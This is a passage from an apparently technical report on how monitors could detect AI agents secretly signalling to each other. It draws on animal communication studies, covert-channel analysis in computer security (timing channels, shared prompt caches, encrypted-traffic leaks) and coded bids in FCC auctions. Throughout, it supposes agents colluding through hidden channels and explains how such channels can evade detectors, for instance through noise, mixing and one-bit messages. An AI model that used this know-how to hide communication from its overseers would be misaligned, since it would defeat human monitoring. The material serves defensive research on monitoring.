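Later work has complicated the first condition. Price, Wadewitz and colleagues (2015), in *Vervets revisited*, measured the acoustic structure of the calls and could distinguish the leopard, eagle and snake alarms well, but vervets also give similar-sounding calls during aggression. Listeners may use the situation to tell the alarms from the aggressive calls. *Context-dependent alarm responses in wild vervet monkeys* tested this in 2019 by playing barks to eight adult females, once during an encounter with a rival group and once at another time. The sample was small, with only 16 trials,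 but the question matters for anyone replaying a suspected signal. If the receiver's response depends on the situation, a replay in the wrong situation could fail to produce that response even though the signal is genuine.

### Elephant calls and a statistical classifier

Vervet alarms are few enough for a person to learn by ear. African elephant rumbles are much harder to learn, because a single rumble can reflect the caller's identity, age, emotional state and situation at once. In *African elephants address one another with individually specific name-like calls*, Pardo, Fristrup and colleagues (2024) asked whether rumbles also identify the elephant they are meant for, without knowing beforehand which features of the sound might do so. Monitoring an AI agent poses a similar problem when its outputs may contain a pattern that nobody can yet describe.

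Pardo and colleagues had 469 elephant calls from 101 known callers to 117 receivers. A random forest, a statistical classifier made of many decision trees, learned to predict the receiver from the sound. It was right 27.5% of the time on the 437 calls whose caller was certain. To estimate how often it would be right by chance, they scrambled the acoustic features and reran the classifier 10,000 times, which gave an average of 8.0%. This is a better baseline than the less than 1% expected from guessing evenly among the 117 elephants, because some elephants received up to 40 of the calls and a classifier can do better than even guessing by favouring them.

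The classifier could still have been recognising the caller. Most receivers in the data were called by only one elephant, so identifying the caller greatly narrowed down the possible receivers. Pardo and colleagues therefore compared calls made by the same elephant. Calls to the same receiver were more alike than calls to different receivers with the same kind of relationship to the caller, and the difference remained after they accounted for the situation and the recording date.

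The date mattered because calls from the same day tend to sound alike. The classifier's training and test sets were balanced by caller and receiver, but calls from the same day could appear in both, which may explain some of its 27.5% accuracy. *Female African elephant rumbles differ between populations and sympatric social groups*, a related study of caller identity, avoided this problem by testing its classifier only on days that were not in the training data. A monitor training a classifier on agents' logs would need to do the same, or the classifier might just learn how busy the machines were on each day.

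Playback provided evidence that elephants can tell calls addressed to them from calls addressed to others. The plan was to play each of 17 elephants two calls from the same caller, at least a week apart, one originally addressed to that elephant and one to another. Fifteen heard both. Most recordings served as the test call for one elephant and the control for another, so a recording that was more exciting in itself would not favour either condition. The elephants approached the loudspeaker sooner after calls addressed to them (p = 0.009), called back sooner (p = 0.005) and gave about 2.4 times as many calls. The other two of the five response measures, both of vigilance, showed no clear difference. The two speed results remain significant after a simple correction for five tests, which sets the threshold at 0.01. The result for number of calls is borderline, because its p-value is given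 as 0.009 in one part of the paper and 0.013 in another.

Critics have focused on the word "name". Yossi Yovel, a zoologist at Tel Aviv University, told National Geographic that fewer than 500 calls is very few for such a study and that more than one caller should use a name. The data partly support him. When the classifier's training data included no calls from a given caller to a given elephant, it identified that elephant as the receiver 1.1% of the time, no better than the 1.4% it averaged on scrambled features. But a separate comparison found some similarity between different callers' calls to the same elephant.

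There is a similar dispute about marmosets. In *Vocal labeling of others by nonhuman primates* (2024), Oren, Shapira and colleagues reported that the monkeys label one another in their calls and respond more consistently to calls directed at them. According to Live Science's *Do other animals call each other by name?*, the cognitive psychologist Kelly Jaakkola objected that the calls were correctly identified only 16% to 61% of the time and might be imitations. Oren and Omer (2025) denied that the labels were imitations in a reply with the same title as the original paper, and said that different families had their own conventions. In July 2026 Jaakkola and colleagues proposed that a name must refer to one individual, stand for that individual in the user's mind and have the same meaning for at least two animals. Jaakkola told Live Science that bottlenose dolphins have the strongest case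 by these criteria, while elephants, parrots and marmosets need more research.

A signal doesn't have to meet that standard. If one elephant has a private call for another, and the other comes, the call can be a signal even if no third elephant uses it. For AI agents, a code that only one pair uses may be the most likely kind, and the 1.1% result suggests that a detector trained on some pairs could completely miss the codes used by others. A classifier that is right only 27.5% of the time can still be strong evidence of a link when the fair baseline is 8%.

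### Pseudoreplication

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether birds can tell their local dialect from a foreign one. She plays one local song and one foreign song to 50 birds, and they respond more to the local song. This shows that the birds can tell those two recordings apart, but they may be responding to something other than dialect, since the foreign recording might have had more background noise or come from a feeble singer. In 1989, Donald Kroodsma criticised birdsong researchers for generalising from so few recordings. The mistake is a form of pseudoreplication, which means treating repeated measurements of one thing as independent tests of a general claim.

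A formula shows why more birds don't help. If an experiment spreads $n$ birds evenly over $k$ recordings, the standard error of the average response is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_r^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}}$$

where $\sigma_r$ is how much the response varies between recordings and $\sigma_b$ is how much it varies between birds. Say $\sigma_r$ is 1 and $\sigma_b$ is 2. With one recording and 100 birds, the standard error is about 1.02, and even a million birds could not bring it below 1. With ten recordings and the same 100 birds it is about 0.37. A researcher who used one recording and forgot the first term would report 0.2, making the result look five times as precise as it is.

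Researchers usually use several recordings so that the result doesn't depend on the quirks of one. *Herring gulls respond to the acoustic properties of men's voices* tested 61 gulls in Cornwall in 2025 with five recordings each of men shouting, men speaking and robins singing. A claim about men's voices in general depends as much on the number of men recorded as on the number of gulls tested. *Rapid song divergence leads to discordance between genetic distance and phenotypic characters* instead built artificial songs from the average pitch and rate of 21 recordings of one subspecies and 10 of the other. Averaging removes the quirks of any single bird, but it tests only the features that the researchers chose to average.

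Some researchers defend using a single recording. *Sex roles in nest keeping* played the begging calls of one brood to blue tits, arguing that this avoided variation between recordings and that parents can't recognise their own brood by its calls. That deals with recognition, but the recorded brood might still have sounded unusually hungry.

### How a cue becomes a signal

Ritualisation is ethologists' term for the evolution of a cue into a signal. A dog's bared teeth became a threat display this way. Once opponents backed off at the sight, a dog could win without fighting by baring its teeth earlier or for longer, so the display could become exaggerated and separate from biting.

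Konrad Lorenz reconstructed such a history by comparing living species of duck. Courting shelducks preen much as they ordinarily do. A courting mallard lifts its wing and runs its bill over it, showing a bright patch, and a mandarin drake only touches one greatly enlarged orange feather. The mandarin's gesture is useless for cleaning feathers and the feather is much more conspicuous than flight requires, but both make sense if females are watching.

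Learning can produce something similar within one lifetime. A young chimpanzee that wants to be carried may at first climb on to its mother, who eventually learns to respond when it merely reaches up. Michael Tomasello and colleagues proposed that apes acquire many gestures this way, though other primatologists think most are innate. For AI agents that learn from repeated encounters, this process is probably a closer parallel than the ducks.

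Exaggeration, such as an agent slowing down for longer than its build requires, would be good evidence of a signal, but its absence means little. In 1984 John Krebs and Richard Dawkins argued that exaggeration evolves when the receiver resists being persuaded. If both sides benefit, signals should shrink into "conspiratorial whispers", because conspicuous ones waste energy and attract eavesdroppers. Two agents that both gain from a covert signal are in this second situation, with the monitor as the eavesdropper.

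### Coordination through traces

The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word "stigmergy" in a 1959 study of termites, but ant trails are easier to experiment on. In a well-known set-up, ants must cross a bridge with two branches of equal length to reach food. Each ant leaves a little pheromone as it walks and tends to take the branch with more of it, which makes that branch more attractive to the next ant. In 1990 Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues described the choice with the formula

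$$P_{\text{left}}=\frac{(20+L)^2}{(20+L)^2+(20+R)^2}$$

where $L$ and $R$ are the numbers of ants that have already crossed on the left and right. The first ant has an even chance of going either way. If 15 ants have gone left and 5 right, the next goes left with probability 0.66, and at 60 to 10 the probability is 0.88. Nearly all the traffic ends up on one branch, and which one it is depends on what the first few ants happened to do.

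The ants influence each other through the trace they leave on the floor of the bridge. An observer who saw only their choices would find a strong correlation and might look for messages passed directly between individuals. Biologists can test for the trace's influence by manipulating it, for instance by swapping the two branches and seeing whether the ants follow the marked one to its new position. The equivalent test with agents is to swap the contents of shared files while leaving the agents unchanged.

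A trace that guides other animals may be either a signal or a cue. Bumblebees tend to avoid flowers on which other bees have recently left chemical footprints, which saves them from visiting empty ones. In 2007, Nehal Saleh, Lars Chittka and colleagues asked whether the bees were marking the flowers. A mark meant for others should differ from what a bee leaves wherever it walks. The researchers found the same chemicals at feeders, at the nest entrance and at a neutral place where the bees had only walked, and concluded that the footprints were cues.

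The same comparison would work for agents. If an agent writes the same notes in a private directory as in a shared one, the notes are probably for its own use. If it adds something only where others can read it, the addition is more likely to be a signal, unless its instructions ask for it.

### Information or influence

Biologists disagree about what makes something a signal. Many think signals carry information, as when one vervet knows there is a leopard and its call lets the others know too. In 1978 Dawkins and Krebs argued that signalling is better understood as manipulation, because selection favours senders whose behaviour gets others to act in ways that benefit the sender. In 2009 Drew Rendall, Michael Owren and Michael Ryan went further, calling "information" a loose metaphor borrowed from human language. They pointed out that many calls act directly on the listener's nervous system,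 as when a sudden shriek startles an animal whether or not the shriek refers to anything.

Seyfarth, Cheney and colleagues replied in 2010 that listeners respond too flexibly for this. Listeners take account of who is calling and what has just happened, which is hard to explain unless the call gives them information. The dispute has not ended, and *What is Animal Communication?* (2026) still describes the theories as fragmented. It favours accounts by the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Mitchell Green that treat animal and human communication as continuous.

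On the information view, a monitor should check whether agent A's behaviour varies with what A knows, and on the influence view, whether A's behaviour changes what B does. A signal usually meets both conditions, but a behaviour can meet only one. Suppose A slows down at the start of every run, and B responds by leaving A the faster of two machines. Because A's slowing never varies, it has zero mutual information with anything A knows, so a monitor that relied on mutual information alone would miss it. Conversely, a pattern that reveals everything A knows is a leak rather than a signal if no other agent ever uses it.

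The influence view is therefore closer to the definition of a signal used here, which requires an effect on the receiver. Information is still valuable evidence because it can appear in the logs before anyone intervenes.

### What carries over to AI agents

Software agents avoid some of the difficulties of studying animals. Elephants remember, so Pardo and colleagues left an average of about a month between playbacks to the same animal, and even then its mood and company could have changed. An experimenter can usually restore an agent to the same saved state before replaying the exact suspected signal and again before replaying a control. No loudspeaker distorts the signal, and the receiver doesn't get used to it. This makes substitution tests on AI agents far cheaper and more precise than playback in the wild. Riley and colleagues also had to wait for a bee to dance, whereas an experimenter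 working with AI agents can decide what the sender knows.

Being able to repeat trials easily also makes pseudoreplication easier, though. Restarting one saved agent a thousand times with one recorded pattern gives a very precise result, but only for that receiver and that recording. Copies of the same model are not independent subjects in the way that 17 elephants are, so the experimenter should vary the recordings, the tasks and, if the claim is general, the models. A failed replay also needs careful interpretation because, as with the vervets, the response may depend on the situation. A pattern that acquired its meaning in earlier exchanges may have no effect on a receiver restored to a point before those exchanges.

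Arguments from evolutionary history apply much less well to AI agents. When biologists say that a dance or an alarm call exists because of its effect, they assume that selection would have removed a behaviour that took energy or added risk without any benefit. They can also compare related species, as Lorenz did. An agent's odd habit may be a week old, unique to one pair of agents and useless. Training may have produced it by accident, and nothing may have removed it since. Elaborateness, effort and risk are therefore weaker evidence of function in an agent than in an animal.

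But a developer can rerun the history that produced a behaviour, which biologists seldom can. It can train the agents once with receivers that respond and once with receivers that don't, and see whether the behaviour appears only in the first case. Researchers have done versions of this with fruit flies and bacteria over many generations, but it isn't practical with slow-breeding animals such as elephants. For AI agents, the test requires the original training set-up and a lot of computing, and it can't help with a code that two agents developed after training.

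## Computer security: measuring leaks through timing and shared resources

Engineers can search a computer system's specification and code for possible channels before anyone uses one. This makes their task easier than that of biologists, who can't list every way one animal might affect another. Engineers can also build a channel themselves, run it next to ordinary programs and count how often a detector tells the two apart.

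### Searching a system for channels

Until the early 1980s, analysts mostly looked for covert channels case by case. Kemmerer (1983), in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, proposed a systematic search. The analyst makes a table with a row for each attribute that more than one process can observe or change, such as a file's size or whether it is locked, and a column for each operation a process can perform. The analyst marks a cell M if the operation can modify the attribute and R if it can reveal something about it. An attribute can serve as a covert channel only if its row contains both letters.

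For two agents that share a machine but may not communicate, a simplified version could group the operations by agent:

| Attribute | Can A change it? | Can B observe it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free disk space | Yes | Yes | Candidate storage channel |
| Processor's response time | Yes | Yes | Candidate timing channel |
| Files in A's private directory | Yes | No | No channel to B |
| Operator's instructions | No | Yes | No channel from A |

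The search must also cover indirect effects. In Kemmerer's example, a login operation reads the password file and then updates a list of active users. A second operation reads only the list, but if the update depends on the password file, the list might reveal something about a password. The analyst therefore adds an R for the password file to the second operation's column and repeats the step until no new entries appear.

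Many overlaps are harmless. Kemmerer dismissed an overlap if the sender and receiver were the same process, if the receiver learned nothing useful, or if the two processes could already communicate legally. In his worked example, a small file system with eight operations, five attributes had both letters but only two were potential channels. The third condition is risky with AI agents. An operator might let two agents exchange messages because a monitor reads them, and a second path that the monitor can't read would still matter.

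Kemmerer did not claim the method finds every channel. When he repeated his analysis on a formal specification of the same file system, he found an attribute the English description had left out. Timing channels are harder to cover than storage channels. Every shared processor has a response time, so the analyst must also ask whether the receiver has a clock and whether the sender can change how long the receiver waits. *Detecting Covert Channels*, a set of lecture notes, treats the matrix as suitable for storage channels only. Kemmerer also assumed that one process runs at a time, which is rarely true of a machine running many agents.

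A search can also produce false leads. The US government's 1993 guide to covert channel analysis, one of the security manuals known as *The Rainbow Books*, separates potential channels from real ones. Information may appear to flow along a path in the code, but the condition that opens it is never met when the system runs. To show that a candidate is real, the analyst has to find a sequence of events that passes information through it.

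### How much leakage to accept

Once analysts have found a channel, they estimate how many bits per second it could carry. The US Department of Defense (1985) set thresholds in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (the Orange Book). Its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classed anything above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak secrets as fast as it normally displayed text. Channels below 1 bit per second were acceptable in most settings. Wherever possible, the system had to be able to audit the use of any channel that might exceed one bit every ten seconds.

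The Orange Book accepted slow channels because they were deeply built into existing designs, and narrowing them would often have slowed the system for everyone. The 1993 guide finds the specific numbers unsatisfactory and says operators should consider what a channel could leak. In one of its examples, a system holds 10,000 satellite images of crops and has a channel that carries 10,000 bits per second. Each image takes about 200 seconds to leak, so an hour yields 18 images, less than 0.2% of the collection, and an auditor would very probably notice. The guide contrasts this with a 64-bit encryption key that stays in use for about eight hours. At 0.1 bits per second, the rate below which the Orange Book did not ask for auditing, the key would leak in under 11 minutes.

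The thresholds are poorly suited to AI agents for the same reason. At 1 bit per second, an agent that works for a whole day could pass 86,400 bits, enough for about 10,800 characters of plain text. It may need far less, since one bit is enough to tell another agent whether a test has begun. Moskowitz and Kang, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, argued that capacity alone is a poor measure of danger and proposed using a "small message criterion" alongside it.

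Capacity estimates normally describe the worst case. Other programs on the machine add noise and delay, which can cut a channel's bandwidth by up to about 75%, but they may not be running. Under the 1993 guide, analysts should therefore assume that the sender and receiver have the machine to themselves.

Auditing is a limited safeguard. The same operation may change a shared attribute, observe it or do neither, depending on its settings and the state of the system. If a log records only which operation ran, an auditor can't distinguish a sender from a receiver, or either of them from an innocent program. Errors are more informative. If a request fails because the disk is full, the program that made it could have learned that. A log of agents' tool calls would likewise need to record which shared attributes each call affected or revealed. Even a complete log may not show what leaked, because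 the sender can encrypt the message first.

### Detecting a channel from timing records

Cabuk, Brodley and Shields (2004), in *IP Covert Timing Channels*, built a channel that carried a message in the arrival times of network packets, then tried to distinguish it from ordinary traffic. Their input was the gaps between 2,000 successive packets. A regularity test divides these into windows of, for example, 100 packets and computes the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the gaps in each window. It then compares every pair of windows $i$ and $j$:

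$$\text{regularity}=\operatorname{STDEV}\left(\frac{|\sigma_i-\sigma_j|}{\sigma_i}\right),\quad i<j$$

Ordinary traffic has busy and quiet periods, so its windows differ and its score is high. The channel used the same timing scheme throughout, so its windows were alike. Its score averaged 4.6, while the averages for various kinds of ordinary traffic ranged from 16 to 62.

A second test sorts the gaps by length and measures the share of neighbouring gaps that are nearly equal. A channel that uses a few fixed delays produces many such pairs. About 40% of neighbouring gaps in the covert traffic differed by less than half a percent, compared with under 15% in the real ordinary traffic. An artificial data set of "normal" traffic was far more regular than the real recordings. A baseline from simulated agents could mislead a monitor for the same reason.

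Both tests caught every example of the simplest channel. The regularity test raised no false alarms, while the similarity test flagged one of the ten ordinary streams at most settings, so its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The regularity test stopped working when the channel's timing varied. The similarity test still worked at most settings, but when Cabuk and colleagues replaced half of the covert traffic with ordinary traffic, it missed 87% to 100% of the channels. This mixing also halved the amount of information the channel could carry.

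Gianvecchio and Wang (2007), in *Detecting Covert Timing Channels*, tried to improve detection by using entropy, a measure of unpredictability. They used two tests because a channel can alter either how common each delay is or the order in which delays occur.

Their entropy test measures how common each delay is by sorting the delays into 65,536 bins. The bin boundaries come from 10 million packets of ordinary traffic, so that a delay in ordinary traffic is equally likely to fall in any bin. If a channel makes some delays more common than they are in ordinary traffic, the sample fills the bins unevenly and its entropy drops.

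The other test looks at order. It uses only five bins and estimates how hard each delay is to predict from the ones before it. Short records cause a problem here, because most long patterns occur only once. The next delay then looks perfectly predictable from the record, even if the delays are random. Gianvecchio and Wang used a corrected measure:

$$CCE_m = CE_m + p_m H_1$$

$CE_m$ is the estimated entropy of a delay given the $m-1$ delays before it, $p_m$ is the share of patterns of length $m$ that occur only once, and $H_1$ is the entropy of a single delay. As $m$ grows, $CE_m$ falls and $p_m H_1$ rises, and the test uses the lowest value of their sum. With delays sorted into five equally common bins, completely unpredictable delays would score 2.32 bits. Ordinary web traffic averaged 1.96 because its bursts and pauses make it partly predictable. Two of the covert channels averaged about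 2.22 because the message determined their delays, which removed the usual bursts and pauses.

Gianvecchio and Wang tested three channels, using 100 samples of 2,000 packets for each. They also ran the regularity test and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. With the false-positive rate set at 1%, the tests detected these shares of the covert samples:

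| Test | Unusual delays | Ordinary delays in an unusual order | Ordinary delays, slightly lengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 100% | 2% | 1% |
| Regularity | 49% | 4% | 2% |
| Entropy | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| Corrected conditional entropy | 100% | 100% | 4% |

Neither entropy test is enough alone, but together they caught all three channels. The paper's figures for the lengthened delays contain an error. The cut-off given for the entropy test is higher than the average score for ordinary samples, so it would flag most of them. The result is probably sound, because a lower cut-off would separate ordinary samples, which averaged 19.4, from covert ones, which averaged 9.4, with little spread in either group.

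The regularity test did badly because ordinary traffic varies widely. If one window contains nearly identical gaps, its $\sigma_i$ is close to zero, and dividing by it produces a very large value that dominates the score. A covert stream with one such window can look ordinary. To keep false alarms at 1%, Gianvecchio and Wang had to set the cut-off so low that the test missed half of the traffic from the easiest channel to detect.

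A 1% false-positive rate is still high for continuous monitoring. If an operator checks 100 innocent agents every hour, one test at that rate raises about 24 false alarms a day, and using both entropy tests could double the number. An alarm also shows only that the timing is unusual, and none of the four tests measures whether any receiver responded.

Good results on a few known channels don't show that a detector will recognise others. Cabuk's dissertation, *Network covert channels*, reported that traffic analysis can counter channels that make no further effort to disguise themselves, but did not claim that it can detect timing channels in general. A later study, *Analytic Study of Features for the Detection of Covert Timing Channels*, used ten techniques, two of which appeared only in the final validation. A detector for AI agents needs this kind of test, because agents may arrive at a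 scheme that no researcher has built.

### Contention inside a processor

Programs that run on the same processor compete for its components. A conflict occurs when one program waits for a component that another is using, or when one program's data displaces another's from the cache, a small, fast memory. In *CC-Hunter* (2014), Chen and Venkataramani proposed counting these conflicts directly instead of inferring them from delays.

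For components such as the connection to main memory, CC-Hunter counts the conflicts in each very short interval. If conflicts happen at random, most intervals have few or none, and higher counts are increasingly rare. A sender has to cause many conflicts close together for the receiver to notice, so a covert channel adds a second group of intervals with high counts. CC-Hunter calculates this group's share of all intervals that contain conflicts. The share was at least 0.9 for known channels and below 0.5 for ordinary programs. It then checks whether similar bursts recur over a period of up to 51 seconds.

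Cache channels leave a different pattern, in which the sender and receiver take turns displacing each other's data. CC-Hunter records $X_i=1$ if the sender displaced the receiver's data at conflict $i$ and $X_i=0$ if the reverse happened. It then measures how well the record matches a copy of itself shifted by $p$ conflicts:

$$r_p=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N-p}(X_i-\bar X)(X_{i+p}-\bar X)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(X_i-\bar X)^2}$$

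Here $N$ is the number of conflicts and $\bar X$ is the average of the record. Regular peaks in $r_p$ as $p$ increases show that the pattern repeats. In one example, the highest peak was 0.89.

On a simulated four-core processor, CC-Hunter detected three types of channel at speeds from 0.1 to 1,000 bits per second. The slowest cache channel showed up clearly only when the researchers shortened the observation window, because long quiet periods had diluted the pattern. They ran 128 pairs of ordinary programs, chosen to compete as much as possible, and had no false alarms, although a true false-positive rate of up to about 2% would be compatible with that result. Two mail servers running together produced bursts, but these fell below the cut-off of 0.5.

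Chen and Venkataramani argue that a sender can't hide among random conflicts, because the noise would ruin its message. They cite a cache channel with an error rate of at least 20% when 64 users shared the processor. But as Lampson had pointed out, noise slows a channel without closing it. A transmitted bit with a 20% chance of being wrong can still carry about 0.28 bits of reliable information. The argument is more convincing for long messages than for short ones, and they acknowledge that CC-Hunter can't detect a leak that happens in a single pass.

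The method also requires changes to the processor. *Towards a Better Indicator for Cache Timing Channels* (2019) notes that CC-Hunter needs detailed information about which program displaced another's data, which may raise hardware costs. To limit that cost, CC-Hunter monitors only two components at a time, chosen by an administrator. A company that rents servers for its agents can't add such hardware.

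### Finding shared state in AI services

Agents can share resources without sharing a machine the company controls, because many of them send requests to the same model provider. Providers often use prompt caching. After processing a prompt, they keep the intermediate results for a while and reuse them if another prompt begins with the same text, so the model starts to answer sooner. If customers share the cache, a fast answer can reveal that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

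Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. They recorded 250 response times for prompts whose beginning another user had already sent, and 250 for entirely new prompts. All the prompts were long strings of random letters, so nobody else could have sent them by chance. If a provider did not cache prompts, both sets of times would come from the same distribution. The researchers compared the sets with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and reported caching only if the probability of such a large difference by chance was below 1 in 100 million. With 250 times in each set, passing this threshold requires the share of prompts answered within some time limit to be at least 27 percentage points higher for the partly repeated prompts, for example 60% against 33% within half a second.

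The main weakness of the packet tests is that they depend on a record of normal behaviour. This design needs no such record because Gu and colleagues produced both conditions themselves. They mixed the two in random order, so a busy server affected both sets equally. Repeating the test with two users in the same organisation, and then with two unrelated users, showed how widely each provider shared its cache.

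They found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers. Anthropic and OpenAI had documented that their chat models shared caches only within an organisation, and the test gave that result for both. The test failed on DeepSeek's service, which reported when it had used its cache but showed no significant difference in response times. A negative result from timing therefore doesn't prove that two users share nothing.

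A single response time was much less informative than a set of 250. Gu and colleagues could identify some cached prompts with near certainty, but would have missed many others. They also failed to reconstruct other users' prompts in practice. One obstacle was that checking whether a prompt is in the cache puts it there, so a second check may detect only the effect of the first. A monitor that probes a resource its agents share can contaminate its evidence in the same way.

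After Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers, at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations. Ending that sharing protects customers from one another, but it doesn't separate agents that belong to one company. Even if each user has a separate cache, the company's agents still share one if they all run under a single user account. In Kemmerer's matrix, the cache is then an attribute that each agent can change and the others can observe. The audit found no one using the cache to communicate. An ordinary customer whose prompt speeds up someone else's answer is leaking a cue.

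### What encrypted traffic reveals

Encryption hides what a model writes but leaves the size and timing of the data packets visible. Many services send an answer in small pieces as the model produces it, so the packets form a pattern that depends on the answer. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether someone watching the connection could recognise the subject of a conversation from this pattern.

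The two Microsoft researchers had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, then sent each version 100 times to the model they were testing. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to recognise the money laundering questions from packet sizes and the gaps between packets, and tested them on versions left out of the training data. They repeated this with 28 models.

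Each classifier's score is its precision (the share of flagged conversations that concern the subject) averaged over all levels of recall (the share of conversations on the subject that it flags). Guessing would score about 50% on these data. The classifiers scored above 98% on 17 of the 28 models. Scores were lowest for Amazon's Nova models, at 71% to 78%, perhaps because the service sent larger batches of text at a time. Packet sizes alone were usually enough to identify the subject, but timing was also informative despite the noise of a real network. For one small OpenAI model hosted by Microsoft, classifiers scored 84% using timing alone and 91% using size alone.

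McDonald and Bar Or also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the target subject. For 17 models, they projected 100% precision while catching 5% to 20% of the target conversations. Their data set is too small to support the projection of 100% precision. Even if all 11,716 unrelated questions had served as tests and caused no false alarms, the true false-positive rate could still be about 0.026%. At that rate, the classifier would raise two or three false alarms for every target conversation in the traffic and catch at most one in five target conversations, so its precision could be below 10%. The experiment shows that the traffic reveals the subject, but not that an eavesdropper could pick out rare conversations with near certainty.

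The pace of a model's output varies with what it is writing about, so an eavesdropper can learn something about the content from the timing. This is a side channel rather than a signal, because the model has no reason to inform the eavesdropper. Since timing varies even when a model isn't signalling, a monitor should compare an agent's timing with that of the same model doing the same task when no other agent can observe it.

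### Removing, blurring and slowing a channel

The surest way to close a channel is to stop sharing the resource behind it. How much efficiency this loses depends on why the system shared the resource. According to the 1993 guide, giving each process a fixed share of memory removes one channel but wastes memory whenever a process doesn't need its full share. Letting only processes with the same security clearance run at once removes some timing channels, but in the worst case it leaves all but one processor idle. Other separations add little overhead, such as keeping separate lists of names for the objects that processes use to communicate.

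For prompt caches, Gu and colleagues recommend a separate cache for each user. They expect this to keep much of the speed advantage, because unrelated customers seldom send prompts with the same long beginning. That reasoning doesn't apply to a company whose agents all start from the same long instructions, because the provider would have to process those instructions again for each agent. The provider could instead keep the shared cache and delay fast answers so that they take as long as slow ones. Users would lose the speed advantage, but the provider would still save computation.

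Adding noise makes a covert signal harder to read while letting programs continue to share a resource. Sometimes this adds almost no overhead. Many older systems numbered new processes consecutively, which let one program detect that another had started a process, and assigning the numbers at random nearly eliminated that channel. Fuzzy time, which randomises the relation between the clock a program sees and real time, slowed a VAX computer by 5% to 6%. An operator can also run dummy programs to create the interference found on a busy machine, but they slow legitimate work.

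Noise doesn't always give enough protection. McDonald and Bar Or tried adding random padding to packets, sending text in batches and inserting extra packets. Each made the subject harder to recognise, but none hid it completely. Batching also delays the text users see, while padding and extra packets use more bandwidth.

Limiting the rate works best where innocent programs rarely use the operation that carries the information. If a channel depends on requests that fail because a resource has run out, the system can delay the error message. This has little effect on ordinary users, who seldom see that error, but a sender and receiver have to wait for it repeatedly. If the channel depends on a routine operation, the delay slows everyone. A rate limit also does little against a one-bit message, because the message would still arrive, just later.

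Cabuk and colleagues noted that a sender who knows that a network disturbs packet timing may transmit more slowly. They added that detecting a channel may be better than disrupting it, because detection can also locate the compromised machines.

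## Markets: bids and prices that carry messages, and those that do not

Security researchers can build a covert channel and check whether a detector catches it. Antitrust investigators usually start from a record of past bids or prices and have to work out whether the firms were communicating. Some firms have put messages into their bids or prices, while other firms and some pricing algorithms have reached high prices without sending any messages.

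### Code bids in the US spectrum auctions

Between August 1996 and January 1997 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, auctioned 1,479 radio licences for mobile phone services, three in each of 493 numbered local markets. Bidding stayed open on every licence until a round passed with no new bids, and after each round the FCC published all the bids with the bidders' names. Firms could bid any whole number of dollars above a minimum, so on a bid of several hundred thousand dollars they could choose the last three digits at almost no cost.

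*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes how USWest used the last three digits of its bids to warn a rival, McLeod. Both wanted Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. In round 59 USWest bid $313,378 for Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had held the highest bid since round 24. McLeod had to pay $58,000 more than its earlier bid to take Waterloo back, and it bid for Rochester again. USWest then bid $62,378 for Marshalltown, another market McLeod held, and McLeod stopped bidding for Rochester.

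To find out how common this was, Cramton and Schwartz wrote a program that searched all 23,157 bids for ones that seemed meant to punish a rival. It flagged a bid if the bidder had shown no interest in that market for ten rounds, the rival it displaced had outbid it for another licence in the previous two rounds, and the bidder was still pursuing that other licence. The program returned 1,397 candidates from rounds 10 to 40 and 559 from later rounds. Because there were so many early candidates, the researchers looked for uncoded punishments only after round 40, but they looked for codes throughout. After checking by hand, they confirmed 37 bouts of punishment, 23 of which included codes.

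The hand check was partly subjective. For example, when a rival backed down after a single uncoded bid, Cramton and Schwartz sometimes treated it as a coincidence, and they acknowledge that this may have excluded the signals that worked fastest. The codes are harder to dismiss, because if the last three digits had been random, only about two of the 1,956 candidates would have ended in the number of the disputed market. The 23 coded bouts included more than 90 bids that ended in market numbers.

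Bidders' last digits were not random. One firm, NorthCoast, ended many of its bids in 011 as a kind of signature. In earlier auctions, GTE had ended bids in the digits that spell "GTE" on a telephone keypad. An investigator therefore needs to know how each bidder normally ends its bids before treating an ending as a code.

Only six of the 153 bidders signalled regularly, but they won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. The signalling bidder won the disputed licence within five rounds in 12 of the 23 coded bouts and 7 of the 14 uncoded ones. Codes made the signals easier to find, but in this small sample coded signals were not clearly more effective than uncoded ones.

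Prices on the licences won through signalling were close to what a statistical model predicted. The estimated loss was $12 million to $18 million in an auction that raised over $2 billion. Yet on the two blocks of licences open to firms of any size, the six signalling bidders paid $2.52 per person covered, while the others paid $4.34. Cramton and Schwartz suggest that firms signalled where competition was strongest, and that the threat of punishment kept prices down elsewhere. The six may also have paid less for other reasons, and Sprint's unusually high bids account for part of the gap. Still, an investigator who looked for harm only where signals appeared could miss most of it.

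### What rivals did, and what the FCC changed

In 1998 the government sued three of the bidders. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Omnipoint Corp* (1998) explains that an ordinary bid is ambiguous because the firm may have wanted the licence all along, spotted a bargain, or needed to bid on something to stay eligible for later rounds. According to the department, Omnipoint removed this ambiguity by using codes that served no legitimate purpose in the auction. The department's main example is Omnipoint's dispute with NextWave over Toledo, Ohio, which was market 444.

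| Round | What happened |
|---|---|
| 167 | NextWave takes Salisbury from Omnipoint with a bid of $51,000 |
| 168 | Omnipoint bids $1,251,015 for Toledo, which NextWave held |
| 169 | NextWave takes Toledo back for $1,377,001 |
| 170 | Omnipoint bids $1,515,002 for Toledo. It also bids $67,444 for Salisbury and $513,444 for Lancaster, another NextWave market, then withdraws both |
| 171 | Omnipoint bids slightly less for the same two, $66,444 and $512,444, and NextWave outbids it with $68,000 and $514,000 |
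| 172 onwards | Nobody bids for any of the three |

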